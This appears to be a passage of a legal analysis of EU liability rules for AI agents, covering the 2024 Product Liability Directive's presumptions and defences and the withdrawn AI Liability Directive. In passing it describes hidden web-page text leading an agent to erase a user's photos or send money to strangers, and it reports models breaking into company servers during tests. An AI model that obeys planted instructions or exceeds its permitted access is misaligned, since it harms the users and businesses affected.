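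The structure of Article 10(4) favours the claimant. On the vendor's reading, whenever a causal link is likely, a defect must be at least as likely, so there would be little reason to let the claimant show "both". It makes more sense for the court to presume the defect first and then ask whether that defect is a likely cause of the damage. Courts also commonly judge each element of a claim separately, without multiplying their probabilities. Irish law already accepts this result under the ordinary standard.

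Whether courts should accept it is a harder question. The aim of Recital 48 is to apportion risk fairly without reversing the burden of proof, and it is hard to call a rule fair if vendors are not responsible in most of the cases they lose. But the vendor knows far more about its agent than the claimant does and can try to disprove each point. Germany's ordinary standard of proof also produces many wrong results, since a claimant who is 80% likely to be right loses.

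The problem should be smaller for agents in practice than the example suggests. If the alleged defect is that the agent erases photos without checking them, and the photos are gone, then the defect, if it existed, very probably caused the loss. With a 0.56 chance that the agent was defective and a 0.95 chance that such a defect caused the loss, the chance that both are true is about 0.53.

The problem is more serious if the claimant alleges a vague defect, such as general unreliability, and then attributes her loss to a different error. Courts could prevent this by requiring her to rely on the same specific defect throughout. With that safeguard, the separate assessment seems reasonable, even though a vendor will occasionally have to pay in a case it more likely than not should have won.

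### Whether a readable trace removes the difficulty

A vendor that discloses a complete trace with a clear timeline will argue that the claim is no longer excessively difficult to prove. McCann FitzGerald made a similar argument about the whole rule, writing that disclosure would close any gap in knowledge and that most claimants have help from experts and lawyers. It added that regulators publish a good deal of safety information about medicines and medical devices. No comparable public record exists for desktop agents, so that last point does not help someone with a claim over one.

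The parliamentary committee's version of the recital would have let the defendant contest the claimant's difficulty in proving her case by showing that she had enough evidence. The final version omits this example but still lets the defendant contest "the existence of excessive difficulties". So the defendant can defeat the presumption by showing that a good trace of the agent's actions gives the claimant the evidence she needs, depending on which defect she alleges.

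If the trace shows that the controlling software skipped an approval request that the settings required, the claimant can prove the defect in the ordinary way and does not need the presumption in Article 10(4). The vendor would be right that she no longer faces excessive difficulty in proving it.

The trace is less helpful if the software worked as designed and the model chose the wrong folder, because it shows the choice but may not explain it. The claimant may not need the explanation, though, if she argues that a safe agent would have moved the photos to a recycle bin. That argument is about the vendor's design, and an ordinary software expert can assess it, so a court could reasonably find that it is not excessively difficult to prove.

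The difficulty remains if she instead sues the model developer and alleges that the model itself was defective. She might have to show that training left the model with a dangerous tendency to mistake personal files for clutter, which a timeline of a single run cannot establish. Recital 48 gives a similar example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

When the trace is missing, by contrast, the claimant can easily argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she has little evidence that a defect is likely. Article 10(4) will therefore probably help most where the record is incomplete, or where it is complete but does not explain what the model did.

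The parties also need to know early on whether the rule applies. McCann FitzGerald feared that, to give the defendant time to prepare, courts would have to decide this well before the trial in a long and expensive "mini-trial". For a claim worth €1,500, a separate hearing with experts would make little sense. German judges must already point out important legal issues to the parties, so a judge could say after disclosure that she is inclined to accept that the case is too difficult to prove, and give the vendor a few weeks to respond with evidence.

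## How a defendant rebuts a presumption, and which defences remain

Article 10(5) of the 2024 Directive lets a defendant rebut any of the presumptions by proving that the agent was not defective or that the defect did not cause the damage. Article 11 lists defences that work even if the agent was defective and caused the damage. A vendor can combine a rebuttal with a defence in one case. It might argue that its agent was safe and that, if the court disagrees, nobody could have discovered the defect.

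### Raising doubt and disproving a defect

A vendor will usually start by disputing the fact on which a presumption rests, because that takes less evidence than rebutting the presumption itself. For example, the claimant has to prove that the agent obviously malfunctioned, so the vendor only has to leave the court in doubt about that. If a trace shows that the user named a folder and told the agent to delete it, the agent probably didn't malfunction, and no presumption arises.

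Once the claimant has proved the malfunction, any remaining doubt about the defect counts against the defendant. *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because the defendant must then show that there was no defect or that it did not cause the damage.

| Ground for the presumption | Evidence that could rebut it | Likely reply |
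|---|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | Tests showing that the agent reliably asks before it erases personal files | The vendor chose which tests to show |
| Breach of a safety rule | Proof that the agent was just as safe without the required feature | The breach is itself a defect under Article 7(1) |
| Obvious malfunction | Proof that malware had altered the agent's files | A safe agent would have detected the change |
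| Damage typical of the defect | A disk log showing that the photos vanished before the agent's first command | The computer's clock was wrong |
| Complex case in which a defect is likely | A complete trace, a large series of tests, or a more likely cause | The tests did not resemble her disk |

The Directive doesn't specify how sure the court must be before a presumption is rebutted. The German bill in the Bundestag document has no rebuttal clause, but Germany's Code of Civil Procedure generally lets a party disprove a presumed fact to the usual standard of near certainty. That standard may not apply in complex cases, because the German government regards Article 10(4) as lowering the standard of proof. A vendor could therefore argue that it only has to show that the defect is unlikely.

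The difference can decide a case. In the earlier example of a partial trace, the chance of a defect was 0.56. Suppose the alleged defect is an error in one deletion task in 2,000, which 1,000 test runs would miss about 61% of the time, and the agent passes such a test. An agent without the defect always would, so the chance of a defect falls to:

(27 × 0.61) / (27 × 0.61 + 21) = 0.44

This is enough if the vendor only has to show that a defect is no longer likely. To show with 95% certainty that there was no defect, it would need about 6,400 error-free runs. The Directive calls the rule a presumption, which favours the stricter reading, but the lighter burden seems fairer. The aim in recital 48 is to avoid reversing the burden of proof, and requiring near certainty from the vendor after the claimant has shown a probability of 0.56 would come close to a reversal.

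### Evidence produced after a refusal

A vendor that disobeyed a disclosure order may later want to use the withheld trace to rebut the resulting presumption of defect. Article 10(5) lets the vendor rebut this presumption like the others, and does not exclude the withheld material. Recital 43 leaves sanctions for disobeying a disclosure order to national law, so whether the vendor can use the trace may differ between member states.

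There is good reason to be strict about late disclosure, since a vendor that could always produce the trace at the last moment would lose little by waiting to see whether the claim failed without it. But a complete ban on late disclosure would often make the presumption impossible to rebut, because the trace may be the only good evidence of what happened.

Under German procedure, a judge can set a deadline and reject later evidence if it would delay the case and the vendor has no good excuse. The limits on new evidence are tighter on appeal. Within those limits, a court could sensibly accept the trace late if the vendor hands over everything the order covered, gives the claimant's expert time to examine it and pays the extra costs. If the vendor produces only the 20 lines that help its case, it is still withholding evidence, and the presumption should stand.

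### Defects that arise after sale

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. A kettle maker can use this defence if a repair shop wired the kettle wrongly. Article 11(2) rules the defence out if the defect is due to any of the following within the manufacturer's control: software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. An AI agent is software that its vendor can normally update, so the defence will rarely help the vendor.

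Suppose the model developer replaces the model in March, and the agent starts to mistake photo folders for clutter. Even if the vendor did not know about the change, it has probably consented to the new version, because it built its agent on a service that the developer can alter. So it probably cannot avoid liability by proving that the January version was safe.

The vendor is also liable for damage caused by a missing safety update, although recital 51 of the Directive states that the Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. According to recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act, that duty belongs in that Act. The German notes treat updating as an *Obliegenheit*, a duty that nobody can sue to enforce but that a firm neglects at its own risk.

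A vendor may still have this exposure after it ends support, because control depends on its ability to supply updates, whether or not it has promised any. A vendor that stops maintaining an agent in 2029 but could still send it a fix in 2031 arguably remains in control, while an insolvent vendor whose servers are gone does not.

The defence is still available if the cause was outside the vendor's control, such as malware on the user's computer. It may also apply if the owner did not install an update that the vendor supplied. Recital 51 suggests that the vendor is then not liable for the missing update, whereas recital 55 allows a reduction in liability only if the owner was negligent. An owner who was in hospital when the update appeared would win under recital 55 but might lose under recital 51. This conflict will rarely matter for agents that update themselves.

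### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11(1)(e) protects a firm if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence originated in the thalidomide disaster, in which about 4,000 babies were born with malformations after the drug went on sale in Germany in 1957. According to Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), drafts of the 1985 Directive alternated between holding manufacturers liable for undetectable risks and exempting them. The final text included the exemption but let member states remove it.

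The test is objective and asks whether the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed the defect, regardless of what the vendor knew. The Court of Justice set this standard in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95) in 1997. The advocate general gave the example of a study published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation has made that kind of excuse harder to sustain.

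The relevant date is less clear. The article mentions knowledge at launch "or" during the period of control, so a vendor might claim it can choose launch as the relevant date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the German bill uses the moment control ends. According to the notes on the bill, manufacturers must therefore keep following the research and fix defects that become discoverable later. On this reading, a vendor that can still update its agent in 2028 cannot rely on a defect having been undiscoverable in January 2027.

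The defence should fail if hidden text on a web page makes an agent erase someone's photos. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this kind of attack in February 2023, almost four years before the agent in the hypothetical case was launched. The defect is the agent's general tendency to follow strangers' instructions, and the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered that tendency, not whether anyone could have fixed it. The vendor should therefore not succeed by arguing that the attacker's exact wording was new or that no known method stops every attack.

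In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a tiny crack. The bottler could not avoid liability by showing that no inspection would have found the crack, because the danger of such cracks was well known.

Suppose an agent saves space by packing photos into an encrypted archive without storing the password, and nobody has reported an agent doing this before. If it happens once in 2,000 clean-up tasks, 10,000 test runs would have a more than 99% chance of revealing it. An existing method could then have discovered the defect, even if nobody had used it. The vendor has a stronger argument that the defect was undiscoverable if the behaviour appears only after months of stored notes about one user, in combination with one rare backup program. That argument should fail against later victims once the first case becomes known.

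If a developer's unpublished tests had already revealed the behaviour, the developer could hardly claim that it was undiscoverable. The vendor could argue that the unpublished results were not accessible knowledge, and would probably be right unless its contract gave it access to them.

Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 proposal, would remove the defence for AI or read it very narrowly. He argues that unpredictability is a known risk of any product containing AI, so manufacturers must bear it. He objects that scholars who expect the defence to be important for self-driving cars confuse an undiscoverable defect with an algorithm that fails to prevent an accident.

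His argument is convincing for ordinary errors, such as deleting the wrong folder. But taken literally, it would abolish the defence for AI altogether, and legislators kept the defence in a law that mentions machine learning. It is possible to know that models sometimes do strange things and still be unable to find a particular defect.

The defence may matter very little in practice. Wagner reports that no manufacturer is known to have used it successfully in about 40 years in Germany. One reason he gives is that the Federal Court of Justice allows it only for defects in design or instructions, not for manufacturing defects. Another is that courts judge a product by the safety standards of the relevant date, so the lack of a safeguard invented later does not make it defective in the first place.

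### States that remove the defence

Article 18 lets states keep existing rules that make firms liable for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 Directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence that a defect was undiscoverable for all products, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. A state can also introduce new exclusions if they are proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific categories of products. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

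A state could try to exclude AI agents in this way. Izquierdo Grau warned that leaving the choice to states could lead to unequal treatment of AI manufacturers. Wagner thinks excluding further categories would be hard to justify, because if the defence is wrong, it is wrong for every product. He therefore supports the German bill, which keeps the defence except for certain genetically modified products. If an agent behaves in a truly new way, the outcome could depend on where the injured person lives.

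### Defences for developers and modifiers

A model developer can escape liability under Article 11(1)(f) by proving that the agent's defect is attributable to the agent's design or to the vendor's instructions to the developer. Suppose the model sometimes mistakes photos for clutter, and the vendor let it delete files permanently without asking. The developer would argue that a sensibly designed agent would have a recycle bin, because every model makes mistakes. The vendor would reply that the model it bought was supposed to be able to recognise a photo folder.

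Both may be right, and the Directive does not settle whether the developer then avoids liability. It would be better to limit the defence to cases where the vendor's choices fully explain the defect. Otherwise a developer could avoid liability whenever the vendor might have added another safeguard, and joint liability under Article 12 would rarely apply to models.

The vendor's standing instructions to the agent are part of the agent's design, which the developer can also rely on in its defence. They are not "instructions" under this defence, because they go to the model and not to the firm that makes it. If the vendor had asked the developer to train a version that interrupts users less often, that request would count as an instruction.

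The developer bears the burden of proof, but the vendor holds much of the evidence. Article 9 provides for disclosure between claimant and defendant, not between two defendants. The claimant can request the vendor's files, and she may benefit if each firm produces evidence against the other.

Under a narrower defence, a firm that substantially modifies someone else's agent is not liable if it proves that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. A reseller that adds a payment tool could escape liability for an error that was already in the file manager, but one that replaces the model would find this much harder to prove, since the model influences almost everything the agent does.

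Under Article 11(1)(d), a firm also escapes liability if compliance with the law caused the defect. The firm would have to show that the law required the dangerous feature, for instance that agents had to erase certain files automatically, and not just that it followed a rule.

### Recourse between vendor and developer

If both firms are liable, a vendor that has paid the claimant's full €1,500 can seek a share from the developer under Article 14 and national law. The German bill divides the cost mainly by how far each firm caused the damage, so if a court attributed two thirds of the damage to the model, the vendor could recover €1,000. According to the bill's notes, the cost is expected to end up with the firm best able to avoid the defect.

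The vendor may have trouble proving this share. The presumptions in Article 10 help people who claim compensation for their own damage, and probably do not help one firm claiming against another. A vendor that lost because the court presumed a defect would have to prove that the model really was defective.

Contracts can also prevent recourse. Article 12(2) expressly allows the manufacturer of the whole product to agree not to seek recourse against a small software firm. EU rules define a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets, counting linked companies. The largest model developers are far too big to qualify.

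The German notes treat the provision as merely clarifying the general freedom to make contracts, so they reject the inference that large firms may not exclude recourse. On that view, a large developer could require a small vendor to bear the whole loss. This may be lawful, but it does not fit well with the aim of making the firm that could have prevented the defect pay for the harm.

### Attacks by strangers

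If a stranger's attack and a defect in the agent together cause the damage, Article 13(1) does not allow the court to reduce the vendor's liability to the victim. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a product's cybersecurity weakness. A victim whose photos disappeared because of an attacker's hidden text can therefore recover the full cost of restoring them from the vendor, even if the attacker is far more to blame. The vendor may pursue the attacker if the attacker can be identified.

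The rule applies only if the agent is defective, so a vendor can still argue that its agent was as safe as the public is entitled to expect and that an unusually skilled attacker defeated it.

Other firms count as third parties too. If a faulty thermostat contributed to the burst pipe in variant B, the vendor of a defective agent still owes the homeowner the full repair cost. According to the German notes, this rule protects only the victim, so the vendor and the thermostat's manufacturer can divide the cost if both are liable.

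### The user's own fault

Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The vendor will cite the permissions she granted, but granting full access is weak evidence of fault if the agent cannot work without it. The vendor designed the product to need that access and should expect users to grant it.

Clicking "yes" in a confirmation window can count more heavily against the user, depending on what the window said. If it named the photo folder and its backup and warned that deletion was permanent, she was probably careless to click without reading it. A court might reduce her compensation from €1,500 to €1,000, or refuse it altogether. If the window only offered to "clean up 212 unused items", she had no reason to suspect that her photos were among them.

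It also matters how often the agent asked for approval. Even if frequent requests caused approval fatigue and made the design defective, the user could still be at fault for clicking without reading, since most people know that they should read a warning about deletion. But it would be inconsistent to blame the vendor for causing that fatigue and then place most of the loss on the user.

Ticking a box that allows all deletions falls somewhere in between, since she agreed only to lose clutter. She had also kept a backup, so the vendor cannot argue that she failed to take the usual precaution.

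In variant B, the vendor could argue that anyone who leaves a house unattended during a frost should have someone check it. This is a fair point against an owner who ignored a low-temperature alert on her phone for two days. If a court reduced her €12,000 claim by a quarter, she would receive €9,000. If the vendor had advertised that the agent would look after the heating while she was away, she was hardly careless to rely on it.

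Another person's fault may also count against her. Under the German bill, this applies to property damage if that person had actual control of the property, for example a friend living in the house who switched off the alerts. The provision does not mention data, so if her husband had ticked the box on her computer, the vendor probably could not use it to reduce her claim for the photos.

### Contract terms and time limits

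A vendor cannot avoid these claims through its terms of use. Article 15 prohibits any contract term that limits or excludes liability to the injured person, so neither "use at your own risk" nor a cap at the subscription price has any effect. Clicking a confirmation can be evidence of the user's fault, but it cannot waive her rights under the Directive. National contract and consumer law governs terms about losses that the Directive does not cover, such as the €9,000 in variant C.

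Time limits protect vendors. The claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable firm. Her right generally expires ten years after the product's launch, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but according to recital 58, ordinary updates do not. The vendor of an agent launched in 2027 and updated weekly might therefore be free of liability under the Directive for new accidents by 2038, even though it still controlled the software. To hold the vendor liable, a claimant would have to show that one of those updates was a substantial modification.

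## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Businesses cannot claim compensation under the 2024 Directive, which also excludes most cases of financial loss, breached privacy and discrimination. People who suffer such harm usually have to sue under national fault-based liability law and prove that a firm breached a duty of care. The European Commission's withdrawn *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made this easier where an AI system caused the damage.

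The proposal would have added only a right to evidence (Article 3) and a presumption about causation (Article 4), without creating any new liability. National law would still have decided what counts as fault, which losses a victim can recover and what standard of proof applies. Member states could also have kept rules that were better for claimants.

The Commission described rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" for easing the burden of proof. Most businesses that answered its consultation considered strict liability disproportionate, but consumer organisations wanted it, along with compulsory insurance. The Commission left both questions to a review five years after the deadline for member states to adopt the rules.

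### Evidence about high-risk systems

Article 3 let a court order a firm to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. The order could go to the system's provider or to a firm that used it. Someone who had not yet sued could also apply, but only if the firm had refused her request for the evidence. She had to present enough facts to make a claim plausible, much as under the 2024 Directive.

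Access to evidence before a lawsuit would have helped people with small claims, who could have seen it before risking the other side's legal costs. According to recital 17, early access would also have spared courts and firms some hopeless cases.

The withdrawn directive would have let a claimant obtain evidence from a firm she was not suing, if she had first made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. Under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, a claimant who sues only the vendor cannot use a disclosure order to get the model developer's test records.

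Article 3(3) would also have allowed orders to preserve evidence, but apparently only for people who had already sued. It gives this right to a "claimant", whereas the right to disclosure also belongs to a "potential claimant". If a provider deleted an agent's traces after 30 days, a victim would have had to sue or obtain disclosure within that time.

Under the proposal, if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence at its disposal, the court would have had to presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the evidence "was intended to prove". This wording avoids a problem in the 2024 Directive, which does not specify which defect a court should presume when a vendor withholds everything. If a vendor disobeyed an order to disclose its records on human oversight, for example, the court would have presumed that the oversight was inadequate. The presumption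 would not have applied to a firm that had only refused a claimant's first letter requesting the records.

The Commission limited Article 3 to high-risk systems because the AI Act requires detailed records only for those. According to Recital 18, expecting the same documentation for lower-risk systems would be disproportionate. This reason is not entirely convincing, because a disclosure order covers only evidence that a firm already has. Extending the article to other systems would not have required firms to keep more records, although some might have kept more as a precaution.

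### The link between fault and output

In a fault-based claim over AI, the claimant has to connect the firm's carelessness to what the system did, and then connect that to her loss. Article 4 helped only with the first connection. Her case would have had these steps:

1. The defendant breached a duty of care. The claimant had to prove this, unless the court presumed it because the defendant had disobeyed an order.
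2. The breach influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one. The court presumed this if the conditions of Article 4 were met.
3. The output, or its absence, caused the damage. The claimant had to prove this.

For an agent, the output would include a command to delete a folder or pay a bill.

The breached duty had to be directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, and it had to be "reasonably likely" that the breach had influenced the output. Recital 25 gives the example of a duty to keep an AI system within a certain area of operation. The link is reasonably likely if a firm neglects that duty and the system causes damage outside the area, but not if the firm only failed to register the system with an authority.

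Recital 15 excluded cases in which an AI system gave advice and a person then decided what to do. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI. If an agent displayed a delete command for its user to run, a claim for the resulting harm would therefore have been difficult under this proposal, as it is under the 2024 Directive.

### Different rules for different systems and defendants

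If the defendant was the provider of a high-risk system, the claimant could use Article 4 only for breaches of certain duties in the AI Act. These concerned:

- the quality of training data;
- transparency towards the firms that use the system;
- human oversight;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- prompt correction, withdrawal or recall of a system that breaks the rules.

The list does not include the duty to keep logs. A missing log can lead to a presumption of defect under the 2024 Directive, but it would not have been enough for the presumption in Article 4. A claim against a firm that used a high-risk system could have rested on the firm's failure to follow the instructions, monitor the system or stop using it when necessary, or on its use of unsuitable input data.

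The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For all other AI systems, it applied only if the court considered the link "excessively difficult" to prove. The 2024 Directive uses similar wording for complex cases, but its presumptions can cover the defect as well as causation.

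The directive would have given private users extra protection. Suppose the burst pipe in variant B had also flooded a neighbour's cellar, and the neighbour sued the homeowner. The presumption would not have applied merely because the homeowner had switched the agent on. It could have applied if the homeowner had materially interfered with how the agent operated, for instance by removing a minimum temperature the vendor had set, or if the homeowner was required and able to set the conditions of use and had failed to do so.

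### The deleted photos

The consumer whose photos disappeared could not have used Article 3, because her desktop agent is not a high-risk system. She would have had to prove the vendor's fault with whatever evidence she could get under German law.

German courts already help people who sue manufacturers on the basis of fault. In the fowl plague case of 1968, a farmer's chickens died after a vet injected them with a contaminated vaccine. The Federal Court of Justice held that once a defect has caused damage, the manufacturer must show it was not at fault. The withdrawn proposal would have left this rule in place. But the claimant must still prove the defect, and the 2024 Directive gives her more help with that.

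Article 4 might have helped her if she had accused the vendor of poor testing. Suppose she could show that the vendor never tested the agent on a disk with family photos. The vendor would reply that the error was too rare for a test to reveal, so proper testing would not have prevented the delete command. A court could have presumed that the poor testing led to the command if this was very hard for her to prove. She would then have used her system log to show that the command destroyed the photos.

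However, she would first have had to find out what the vendor had tested, and Article 3 gave her no access to the test records. If she instead argued that the vendor carelessly left out a request for approval, the causal link would be easy to understand and she would hardly need a presumption. The proposal would therefore have added little to her claim under the 2024 Directive, which lets her obtain disclosure without proving carelessness.

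### The stolen €9,000

Variant C looks like a better case for the withdrawn proposal, because the 2024 Directive does not cover the money the agent sent to a stranger. In its memorandum, the Commission describes the proposal as helping with claims for "any type of damage and any type of victim". But recital 10 left the types of recoverable damage to national law, and German law is restrictive.

German tort law protects health, property and similar interests, but generally not money as such. A victim can recover pure economic loss if the defendant harmed her intentionally in a way that offends good morals, or broke a law meant to protect her finances. Neither exception seems to apply to a vendor that carelessly let its agent make payments after reading strangers' web pages. A claim against that vendor would probably have failed before Article 4 became relevant.

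She has a better claim under her contract with the vendor. German contract law compensates lost money and presumes that a party in breach was at fault. The proposed directive did not apply to contractual claims, so its withdrawal does not affect them.

The proposal could have mattered more in France, where anyone who harms another person through their own fault must generally compensate all the resulting damage, including financial loss. Suppose an agent receives an error message from the booking page of a restaurant in Lyon and repeats its request until it has reserved every table. Nobody comes, and the restaurant loses €4,000. The restaurant has no contract with the agent's vendor, and the 2024 Directive excludes its claim both because it is a business and because it suffered no physical damage.

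The owner could sue the vendor for failing to limit repeated bookings. If it was unclear whether such a limit would have changed the agent's behaviour, Article 4 might have let the court presume that it would. But the owner would still have had to prove the failure without a disclosure order under the directive, because those orders covered only high-risk systems and an agent that books tables is not high-risk.

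### Privacy and discrimination

The proposal would have helped victims of privacy breaches less than its broad aims suggest, because the GDPR already gives them a right to compensation. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (C-667/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that this liability depends on fault, but that the firm responsible for the data must disprove fault. If a vendor's agent sends someone's medical file to a stranger, and the vendor is responsible for that processing, the victim does not have to prove that the vendor was careless, but she must still prove the breach, her damage and the causal link between them.

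Discrimination at work is a stronger case for the proposal, because AI systems that select job applicants are high-risk. EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, but the applicant may be unable to find them. In *Meister* (C-415/10), a Russian-born engineer applied twice for a job at a German software company and never got an interview. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, although a court could take into account the company's refusal to give any information.

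Article 3 could have given a rejected job applicant access to the logs and tests of the system that ranked her, even before she sued. She could then have checked whether it gave lower scores to people with foreign names. But if a manager had read the ranking and decided not to interview her, the employer could have relied on recital 15, because the system had only given advice. Many high-risk systems advise people who make the final decision, so this exclusion might have removed some of the cases where disclosure would have been most useful.

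### The two regimes compared

| | 2024 Directive | Withdrawn proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | A defective product, even without fault | Fault under national law |
| Who can claim | Individuals | Anyone whom national law protects, including companies |
| Damage | Injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted private data | Whatever national law compensates, in some states including lost money |
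| Defendants | Manufacturers, component makers, importers and certain other suppliers | Anyone at fault, including deployers and, within limits, private users |
| Disclosure | Any product, but only during a lawsuit and between its parties | Only high-risk AI systems, but also before a lawsuit and from some firms outside it |
| Preservation of evidence | No rule | Court order at the claimant's request |
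| Presumptions | Defect, causal link or both, under the conditions in Article 10 | Breach of duty if the defendant disobeys an order; link between fault and output |
| Timing | Products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 | Damage after the states' deadline for adopting the rules |
| National rules that favour claimants more | Generally forbidden | Allowed |

The difference in timing would have helped people harmed by older agents. The withdrawn proposal applied based on the date of the damage, so a claimant would not have had to argue that an update made an agent released in October 2026 a new product.

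The proposal would also have covered firms that use agents. If a property manager lets an agent control a building's heating and ignores its alarms, a tenant may want to sue the manager as well as the vendor. The 2024 Directive does not make the manager liable merely for using a defective agent.

### Critics who wanted more, and critics who wanted less

In September 2024, the law professor Philipp Hacker published a study of the proposal for the European Parliament's research service. It recommended adding elements of strict liability and extending the rules to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. Hacker also preferred a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, to a directive.

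His wider scope would probably have brought a general-purpose desktop agent under Article 3. Other scholars also found the proposed disclosure too narrow. The criticism is persuasive for agents, because the high-risk category depends largely on a system's intended purpose. The same agent may both rank job applicants and tidy a disk, and its vendor may have the same kind of trace for each task.

In July 2025, Parliament published another study, by the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini. He concluded that neither the 2024 Directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI, and called for a separate strict liability regime for such systems (Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*). According to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*, he also urged the Commission to reconsider and strengthen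 its proposal. A regime limited to high-risk AI would still not have covered the agent that deleted the photos.

Wagner, by contrast, writes in his opinion on the Bundesregierung's bill that the EU rightly abandoned the proposal. He accepts that product liability leaves gaps where AI harms someone's reputation or privacy, but considers general tort law the right instrument for such cases because it lets a judge weigh one person's privacy against another's freedom of expression. That is a good reason to leave the definition of fault to national law, as the proposal did, but a weaker reason to deny victims access to evidence. Wagner himself wants a right to disclosure in all civil cases.

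Parliament's internal market committee also adopted an opinion rejecting the proposal, by 32 votes to 15 on 20 May 2025, and called a directive at this stage "premature" (Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). This argument had some merit, because Article 3 depended on records that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But lawmakers could have delayed the directive's start instead of rejecting it.

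### The withdrawal

Work on the proposal continued until shortly before the Commission abandoned it. The Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) contains a new version that Commission staff had adapted to the final AI Act. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing the work, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the file, *AI liability directive*.

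The European Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal. *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), an annex to its work programme, gives the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and adds that the Commission would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

The announcement came just after a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects already looked poor. Stanciuc describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive.

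Two members of Parliament, Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, tried to save the proposal. In a joint letter, they asked the Commission to update it as part of a planned package on digital law (Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*).

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. Some accounts date it to October because the Official Journal published the notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), on 6 October.

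Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules across the member states (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). In 2022, the Commission had argued almost the opposite, warning that states would adopt their own rules on AI liability if the EU did nothing. It estimated then that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the AI market.

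Virkkunen's argument supports a more uniform law, such as the regulation Hacker wanted, better than it supports having no EU law on the subject. Her argument has some basis, because the proposal set only minimum rules and relied on national definitions of fault, but withdrawing it did not make those national laws any more alike.

Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court. In *Council v Commission* (C-409/13), the Court of Justice held in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal before the Council has acted, but must have reasons that stand up to scrutiny. On 3 December 2025, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided against a lawsuit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

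### The dispute in 2026

Break-ins by AI agents during tests revived the question in the summer and autumn of 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, told Jahangir that several members of Parliament saw gaps in the law because it did not fully protect individuals or European businesses when large AI companies ran harmful experiments.

Parliament debated the global governance of AI on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay.

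Her comparison fits the 2024 Directive, which already treats agents like chargers, better than the 2022 text, which would have required proof of fault.

That text would, however, have met part of her demand on testing. Article 4 applied to damage caused by an AI system through someone's fault, even if no one had put the system on the market. If a model entered a company's servers during a test, the company could have relied on Article 4, provided national law covered its loss. A developer that mistakenly connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet might well have breached a duty of care. But the company would probably have had no access to the developer's records under Article 3, because that article covered only high-risk systems and a model under test need not have a high-risk purpose.

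Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Kokalari accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fall behind American and Chinese competitors. Her political group was not united, though, as Voss, another member, used the same debate to propose an international inspection system for AI with liability requirements.

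Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal in Parliament, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council" and no prospect of an early agreement. He also said that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. According to Jahangir, Virkkunen had repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin a week earlier that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

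The AI Act may help prevent accidents, but it does not compensate the people injured in them. Benifei told Tech Policy Press that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, and the European Commission had made a similar point about safety rules in recital 2 of its 2022 proposal. Síkela's argument about whether governments in the Council would agree to a new law is stronger. Their position may not have changed since 2025.

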